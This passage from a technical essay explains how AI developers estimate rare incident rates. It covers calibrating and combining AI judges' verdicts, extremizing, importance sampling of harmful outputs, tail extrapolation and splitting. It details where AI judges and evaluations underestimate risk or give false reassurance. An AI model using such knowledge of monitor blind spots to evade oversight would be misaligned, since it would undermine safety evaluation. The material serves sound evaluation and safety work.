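| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.001% | 10.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 10.05% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 10.25% | 3.4% |

Setting a floor under the judges' estimates hardly changes the average of their probabilities. When log-odds are averaged instead, a single estimate of exactly zero makes the combined estimate zero, whatever the other judges estimate. Some floor is therefore necessary, but the choice of floor then largely determines the result. A developer who averages log-odds should also report the result with a different floor.

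When forecasts are combined by averaging their probabilities, the Brier score of the combined forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, because squared error is a convex function of the probability. Murphy proves this and notes that the proof doesn't extend to averaging log-odds, although averaging log-odds did slightly better in some of the experiments.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities also reduces the error from a failed run. Murphy's system records a failed run as 50%, which would be a serious error for rare incidents. If four judges give 0.5% and a fifth crashes, the average probability is 10.4%. The average of the log-odds corresponds to 1.4%, which is still nearly three times too high, so it is better to leave the failed run out.

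If the judges had independent evidence, averaging would be too cautious. Bayes' theorem starts with the base rate and adds each judge's change in log-odds:

log-odds(combined) = log-odds(base rate) + Σ [log-odds(p_i) − log-odds(base rate)].

With a base rate of 1%, one judge's estimate of 0.5% halves the odds. Five independent judges who each gave that estimate would halve them five times, which gives a probability of 0.03%.

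That calculation would be a mistake here, because each judge's 0.5% is a smoothing floor that comes from the same 200 transcripts, so the five judges don't provide five independent pieces of evidence for it. AI judges may also miss the same things, especially if they are versions of the same model. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines several models using weights learned from their past forecasts, which can account for such overlap. But two incidents are far too few to learn five weights.

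A simpler approach is to combine the judges' raw verdicts before calibrating. The developer could score each transcript by the number of judges who flag it, then fit one Platt curve to those scores. If five judges find all 200 transcripts safe, Laplace's rule still gives 0.5%, because the sample is 200 transcripts, not 1,000 separate tests.

### Extremizing

Forecasters who combine predictions often extremize them, which is the opposite of smoothing. They multiply the log-odds by a number above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. One reason to do this is that each forecaster lacks some of the information the others have and hedges accordingly. An average keeps this hedging, although the group knows more than any member.

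Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that language models hedge too, often giving 60% to events whose true probability was about 85%. Their forecasting system uses several agents to search the news and a supervising agent to resolve their disagreements. In one case, a model forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. It estimated a 0.13% chance per week that someone would break the record, or about 0.6% for the month, but its final forecast was 3%. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the Paris Olympics fell within that month. The model also lowered its forecast that the record would stand from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks, which is a kind of informal smoothing.

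The correction that Alur and colleagues tested is

log-odds(combined) = (d/n) Σ log-odds(p_i),

where n is the number of forecasts and d is the extremizing coefficient. They show that this is the same as averaging the log-odds and applying a Platt curve with slope d and no shift. In the notation used for Platt's curve, A is −d and B is 0. Extremizing and smoothing can therefore use the same curve. Extremizing makes it steeper, and fitting it to smoothed targets usually makes it flatter.

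The coefficient d was set to the square root of 3, about 1.73, rather than fitted, to avoid tuning it to the benchmark. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the Brier score was 0.1140 without correction and 0.1085 with the log-odds formula. Applying the same coefficient to the average probability lowered the score to 0.1076, slightly better than the 0.1110 achieved by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Fitting the correction on an older set of questions gave 0.1104, so the fixed coefficient did better than one learned from different data.

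A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* applied the same correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1. It made them less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also made them less consistent. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and the squared error in this sum rose by 61%. A mild pull in the other direction, towards the average for a group of related questions, improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.1503.

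Rohan Alur worked on both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the different results. The earlier system combined several runs of o3, whereas each original forecast in the later experiment came from one run of GPT-5.1, with a prompt warning that the scoring penalised overconfidence. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score to 0.1417, so much of the error in a single run was probably random, and extremizing amplifies random error. The later paper doesn't test this explanation, but the two results show that 1.73 is not a general constant for language models.

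### Which probability to move away from

The coefficient comes from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), in which Neyman and Roughgarden proved that moving the average forecast away from the prior estimate improves the worst-case accuracy guarantee. Their proof requires that each additional expert's information adds less than the one before, in a precise sense. The best factor they derive depends on the number of experts and approaches the square root of 3 as that number grows.

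When a yes-or-no question has a prior of 50%, moving an estimate away from the prior also moves it away from 50%. For rare incidents, moving it away from the prior can move it toward 50%. The next table applies the factor 1.73 to two stated risks when the base rate is 1%. The last column uses ordinary probability, as the theorem does, rather than log-odds.

| Stated risk | Away from 50%, log-odds | Away from 1%, log-odds | Away from 1%, probability |
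|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 15% | 7.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.13% |

A stated 5% is five times the base rate, so the judges have seen something worrying. Moving it away from the base rate makes it higher, as it should. Moving it away from 50% lowers it to 0.6%, below the base rate, and turns a warning into reassurance. (The probability scale has its own problem, since any stated risk below 0.42% would become negative.)

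Even with the right starting point, the extremizing factor is only a compromise. Neyman and Roughgarden show that it is best not to extremize at all if experts all have the same information, and to extremize a lot if their information is independent. Five copies of one judge reading the same transcript are much closer to having the same information.

In the example of 200 transcripts, Platt's targets gave 37.75% for the 4 flagged transcripts and 0.5% for the 196 others. Extremizing pushes these estimates away from 50%, to 29.6% and 0.01%. The implied number of incidents falls from 2.49 to 1.20, although reviewers found 2. For the 980,000 unflagged conversations in the earlier release example, the prediction drops from 4,900 incidents to about 100. This reduction comes entirely from a coefficient chosen for a different kind of forecast, and nothing in the evaluation supports it.

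### Why good Brier scores don't settle the matter

The successful test of extremizing provides little evidence about risks this small, because even large relative errors in forecasting them barely change the Brier score. If the true risk is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by (p − q)². Suppose the true risk is 0.5% and extremizing lowers the forecast to 0.01%. The forecast is then one-fiftieth of the true risk, but the expected Brier score rises by only 0.000024. Alur and colleagues found an overall improvement of 0.0064, which is over 250 times as large.

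They note that raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% lowers its Brier score by only 0.000024, and that most of their improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. A method can therefore do well on ordinary questions while badly underestimating rare risks.

Floors go unnoticed for the same reason. Murphy's system restricts agents' forecasts to between 2% and 98%. If an event is practically impossible, forecasting 2% adds 0.0004 to the Brier score. These limits are a sensible precaution on ForecastBench, but the average of any number of these forecasts would still imply at least 20,000 incidents in a million conversations.

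Log loss is more sensitive to a risk estimate that is much too low. If the true risk is 0.5%, forecasting 0.01% instead of 0.5% raises the expected log loss from 0.031 to 0.046. But this penalty appears only if the test set contains incidents. If it contains none, the overconfident 0.01% forecast gets the better score.

### Combine first, then smooth once

Medical researchers face the same choice when they combine small trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* looked at 84 reviews that included trials with no events in one of the two groups. In 72 of them, the researchers added a small correction to those trials before combining the results. Such corrections can change the conclusion. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* gives an extreme example, in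 which a treatment effect was statistically significant until the analysis included corrected trials with no events in either group.

Combining the raw counts first avoids adding a correction to every trial, but simply adding them can also mislead, for example when a developer compares two models on chat and agent tasks.

| | Chat | Agent tasks | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8 of 800 (1%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |
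| Newer model | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |

The newer model is safer on both kinds of task, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because more of its tests were of the dangerous kind. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Weighting each model's two rates by real use solves it. If 80% of real use is chat, the overall rates are 2.8% for the older model and 2.0% for the newer one.

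The developer should therefore keep the raw counts for each type of hazard and the judges' original scores until the final calculation. If risk may differ between types, the developer can combine the counts with a partial-pooling model and average the resulting estimates, weighted by real use. The model needs an explicit prior for the overall risk and for how much the types vary, and the developer should apply this prior once, to the combined evidence. With a uniform prior on a single shared rate, 1,000 clean tests give the 0.1% estimate from the beginning of this section, whether they cover 50 types or 500.

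## How can incident rates far below one in the number of tests be estimated?

With 1,000 clean tests, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.1%. A developer who believes the true rate is closer to 1 in 100,000 could instead use a Beta(1, 99,999) prior, but the tests would then lower the estimate only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 101,000. As in the earlier example of 200 clean tests, the result can't show which prior is right.

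An estimate far below one in the number of tests is therefore almost entirely the prior. To learn more, the developer needs a different kind of test. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

### Enriched sets

One option is an enriched set, which contains enough incidents to compare the judge's scores for unsafe and safe cases. As described earlier, risks fitted on such a set need a correction for the real base rate. In general, the correction is a shift in log-odds:

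log-odds in use = log-odds in the set + log-odds(base rate in use) − log-odds(base rate in the set).

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is an incident equal the base odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the case's score is among incidents than among safe cases. If incidents and safe cases each have the same distribution of scores in the set as in real use, the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the base odds change.

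For example, a set might contain 50 incidents and 50 safe cases when the real base rate is 0.1%. The correction then divides all odds by 999. A case with a 99.9% risk within the set has odds of 999 to 1, so its real risk is 50%.

Platt's targets for this set are 51/52 and 1/52. With a flexible fit, they lower the case's risk within the set from 99.9% to 98.0%, which cuts the odds from 999:1 to 48.5:1. Dividing these by 999 gives the real odds, so smoothing lowers the real risk of an incident from 50% to 4.6%.

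The same arithmetic gives limits for any enriched set. With k incidents and N- safe cases, the corrected odds can't fall below about 1/k of the real base odds or rise above about N- times those odds. In this example, no case can get a risk above 4.9%, because the set has only 50 safe cases. Adding safe cases raises this upper limit even if the developer finds no more incidents.

| Fit | Case with a 50% real risk | Case with a real risk of 1 in a million |
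|---|---|---|
| Exact risks within the set, then shifted | 50% | 0.0001% |
| Platt's targets, 50 incidents and 50 safe cases | 4.6% | 0.0021% |
| Platt's targets, 50 incidents and 5,000 safe cases | 45% | 0.0021% |
| Platt's targets on a weighted set, 50 and 50 | 27% | 1.9% |

In the last row, the developer gives each incident a weight of 1/999 before fitting, so that the weighted set has the real base rate and needs no shift. Scikit-learn sums the weights to calculate Platt's targets, so it treats the 50 incidents as 0.05 of an incident and lowers their target to 0.51. The safe cases keep a target of 1.9%, which is now an estimate of real risk, 19 times the base rate. Fitting without weights and shifting the log-odds afterwards is better.

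The first row assumes that the developer knows the exact risks within the set, but 100 examples aren't enough to determine them. If one group contained all 50 incidents and no safe cases, plain labels would give it a risk of 100%, and the shift wouldn't change that. But the 95% lower bound on the group's risk within the set is 94.2%, which the shift converts to a real risk of 1.6%. The examples are therefore consistent with a real risk anywhere from 1.6% to 100%. Platt's targets give 4.9%, near the bottom of that range.

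Two other sources of error are unrelated to smoothing. First, an enriched set can't estimate the overall incident rate, so the correction needs a real base rate from another source. If that rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the 50% risk would fall to 9%. Second, the collected incidents may differ from those in real use. If they are more blatant, the judge will score them higher than real incidents, and the fitted curve will underestimate the risk for real incidents with middling scores.

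### Calibration after undersampling

A developer who already has a large labelled dataset can build an enriched set by undersampling, which means keeping every positive case and a random fraction π₀ of the negative ones. The shift is then exactly ln π₀, or −6.91 if the developer keeps one negative case in 1,000.

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* examined fitting Platt's curve instead of applying this shift. When the input was a raw probability, the curve gave far too low a risk to the most dangerous cases because it had the wrong shape. If the model is calibrated on the undersampled set and gives a case the probability γ, the true log-odds are ln π₀ plus the log-odds of γ, which rise without limit as γ approaches 1. Platt's curve makes the log-odds a straight line in γ, so they stay finite at γ = 1 whatever the values of A and B. If the input is the log-odds of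 γ instead, the true log-odds are a straight line in the input, and Platt's curve can match them exactly.

The study used labels of 0 and 1 without smoothing. Smoothing would have made little difference, because even the smallest calibration sets had 100,000 cases with about 220 positives. With that many positives, Platt's targets would have lowered high estimates by less than half a percent of their value.

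In a simulation with a million calibration cases, 2.1% of them positive, the root mean square error of the estimated risks was 0.31 percentage points with raw probabilities and 0.03 with log-odds. The total log loss differed by only 0.05% between the two, so a developer comparing log losses could easily have missed the larger error with raw probabilities.

Applying the exact shift has a weakness of its own, because it corrects for the sampling and leaves the model's other errors in place. When the simulated model pushed its probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, the shift alone had an error of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for Platt's curve on log-odds. For a judge that may be overconfident, it makes sense to do both: fit Platt's curve to the judge's log-odds on the enriched set, then shift the result to the real base rate. (The study had complete samples with hundreds of positives,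 so its curves could learn the shift from the data. A developer with two incidents can't do that.)

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the rare event is common, and then reweights the results. For example, a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, so there is a 91% chance that this never happens in 100 series of ten tosses. A biased coin that lands heads 80% of the time produces ten heads in about 11 of 100 series. Each of those series is (0.5/0.8)^10, or 0.0091, times as probable with the fair coin. If 11 of the 100 series are all heads, the estimate for the fair coin is 11 × 0.0091/100, or 0.0010, close to the true value of 0.00098.

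A language model's response is also a series of random choices, one per token, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The developer can therefore sample from a variant of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and calculate how probable each answer would have been under the original model. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the variant, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n answers is

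(1/n) Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x).

On average this equals the original model's true risk, provided that the variant can produce every harmful answer the original can. A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The variant gives one kind 20% of the time, but the other still only 1 time in 10,000. In 500 samples, the common kind appears about 100 times with a weight of 0.0005 each, which adds the correct 1 in 10,000 to the estimate. The rare kind has a 95% chance of not appearing, in which case the estimate is about half the true risk. If it appears once, its weight of 1 makes the estimate about ten times too high. When it doesn't appear, the standard error calculated from the sample is only about 9% of the estimate, so the developer can't tell from it that half the risk is missing.

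In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the risk of a single query. They first showed how much one answer per query can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries, without any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. For each query, they generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

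| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are shares of queries, not of answers. Llama-3.1-8B may still refuse a query 9,999 times out of 10,000 and count towards the 74%.

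Figures like these are sensitive to mistakes by the judge, an AI model that graded every answer. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, there would be a 63% chance that at least one answer to a query with no risk was marked harmful. If the judge's false alarm rate is the same for all five models, the result for Olmo-3-7B means that rate can't be much above 1 in 50,000. False alarms would then explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

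Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from the 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. At that level of risk, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer, and Laplace's rule would then estimate the risk at 0.2%.

The comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about smaller risks. A query with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, its reference value is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are far too low for ordinary sampling to check, including one of 5 in a trillion.

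That estimate was for Phi-4 and a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the riskiest rewording of the gender query had an estimated risk of 0.15%. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be nearly useless for another wording of the same request. To get an incident rate for real use, the developer has to average over the queries people send, and importance sampling over answers doesn't identify those queries. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

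Laplace's rule doesn't carry over to importance sampling, because an imagined incident would need a weight and the rule doesn't specify one. In the example with two kinds of harmful answer, the usual estimate from 500 samples is 0.01%. One imagined incident with a weight of 1 would raise it to 0.21%, and one with a weight of 0.0005 would leave it at 0.01%. If the variant produces no harmful answers, the developer should look for a better variant, since smoothing would only replace the zero with an arbitrary number.

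### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even accurate risks for 1,000 queries don't directly show how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the highest risks in the test set. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the risk p of each test query, meaning the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
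2. Convert each risk to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest risk among n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have risks of at least 1 in a million and the riskiest 0.1% have risks of at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p drops by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the score follows a straight line, −ln p drops by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast risk of the worst query is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000, both far higher than the risk of any query in the test.

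An ordinary test records only whether one response was unsafe. Step 1 provides more information because it measures the risk of an unsafe response, which distinguishes a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1 in 10,000. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured this risk as the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

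The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many values approximately follows one of three patterns, and in the one called Gumbel, the relationship in step 3 is a straight line. The theory doesn't guarantee that the scores follow this pattern, or that the top ten of 1,000 queries are extreme enough to show it. Forecasting this way also magnifies small errors. If the riskiest 0.1% in the example started at 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.27%.

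Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

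Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 to about 22. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Fewer underestimates make a safety forecast more useful, but a third is still a high rate of false reassurance.

The experiments assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to a model's refusals and users who find new uses for the model both break this assumption. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but they could not check this.

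Smoothing matters here only if the developer measures the risks by sampling. A query with no harmful response in 100 samples has an estimated risk of zero and no finite score. In their sampling experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore raised the number of samples from 100 to 500 when fewer than ten queries had an estimated risk above zero. Laplace's rule would instead give each zero-count query a risk of 1/102. If the ten riskiest queries all had zero counts, they would get identical scores, although the method depends on differences between queries. The forecast would then be 1% for a release of any size.

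### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another family of methods, called splitting or subset simulation, divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. If 10% of prompts reach a certain level of severity, and 10% of those reach a higher level, then 1% of all prompts reach the higher level. At each stage, the program keeps the most severe cases and makes small random changes to them, accepting only changes that keep them above the current level.

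Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues built a system of this kind, RareTrap, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They measured wasteful output rather than harmful content, counting responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. RareTrap needs only prompts and responses, so they could run it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as on ten open-weight models.

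For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the stages were as follows.

| Stage | Response length reached | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.0335%, or about 1 in 3,000. The run took 3,700 responses. The same number of ordinary tests would have produced about one response of that length, too few for a useful estimate.

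Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four settings, with five runs in each. In each setting, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those checks and say that much smaller estimates remain unvalidated.

A larger uncertainty is which prompts the probabilities describe. RareTrap uses a random procedure and a second language model to pick its prompts, which are strings of 40 tokens. Changing the second model lowered the estimated rate of endless repetition for Qwen3.8-27B from 5.0% to 0.09%. Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of artificial prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates in real use.

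Splitting also needs a severity scale with many possible values. Response length has thousands of possible values, but a forbidden action either happens or doesn't. A judge's score could serve as the scale, but the judge that Angell and colleagues used gives only five possible scores. If 95% of responses got the lowest score, the program could not pick out the most severe 10%. Eshra and colleagues warn that tied scores can bias the estimates, and RareTrap doesn't yet correct for them.

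Smoothing distorts the estimate only slightly here, because no stage involves a very small share. Applying Laplace's rule to all four stages, with 1,000 responses in each, would raise the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.0335% to 0.0343%. Applying it to 3,700 ordinary tests would add about 0.027 percentage points, nearly doubling a rate this low.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The event was also much simpler. It occurred when a particular token was the model's top choice for the next token after a random input. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, on which earlier researchers had already run about 4.3 billion random inputs from each input distribution. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times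 in that many inputs, so its reference value has a standard error of 48%.

Their splitting method works on the model's internal activations instead of on text. It fits a simple distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then moves through that distribution in stages towards activations that would make the target token the top choice. The fitted distribution is an approximation, and some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to the distribution's poor fit in the tails.

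Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of activations as if they were independent never returned zero, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

Which method came out best depended on the penalty for underestimates. Parulekar and Liu scored an estimate p of a true probability q with the loss

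∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with the integral running from q to p.

With α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate incurs about the same loss as a tenfold overestimate, and splitting had the lowest loss for two of the three models and roughly tied for the third. With α = 2, a tenfold underestimate incurs nearly five times the loss of a tenfold overestimate, and the method that overestimates did better. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer that method, but it did better because of the chosen penalty, not because it was more accurate.

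The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is exactly zero. Platt's targets also do this, but they change the estimate itself, while ε changes only the score, so a zero estimate stays zero and still receives a large penalty. However, Platt's targets can't practically be as small as ε. With α = 1.5, ε was 3.5 × 10^−12, and a lower target that small would require nearly 300 billion safe cases.
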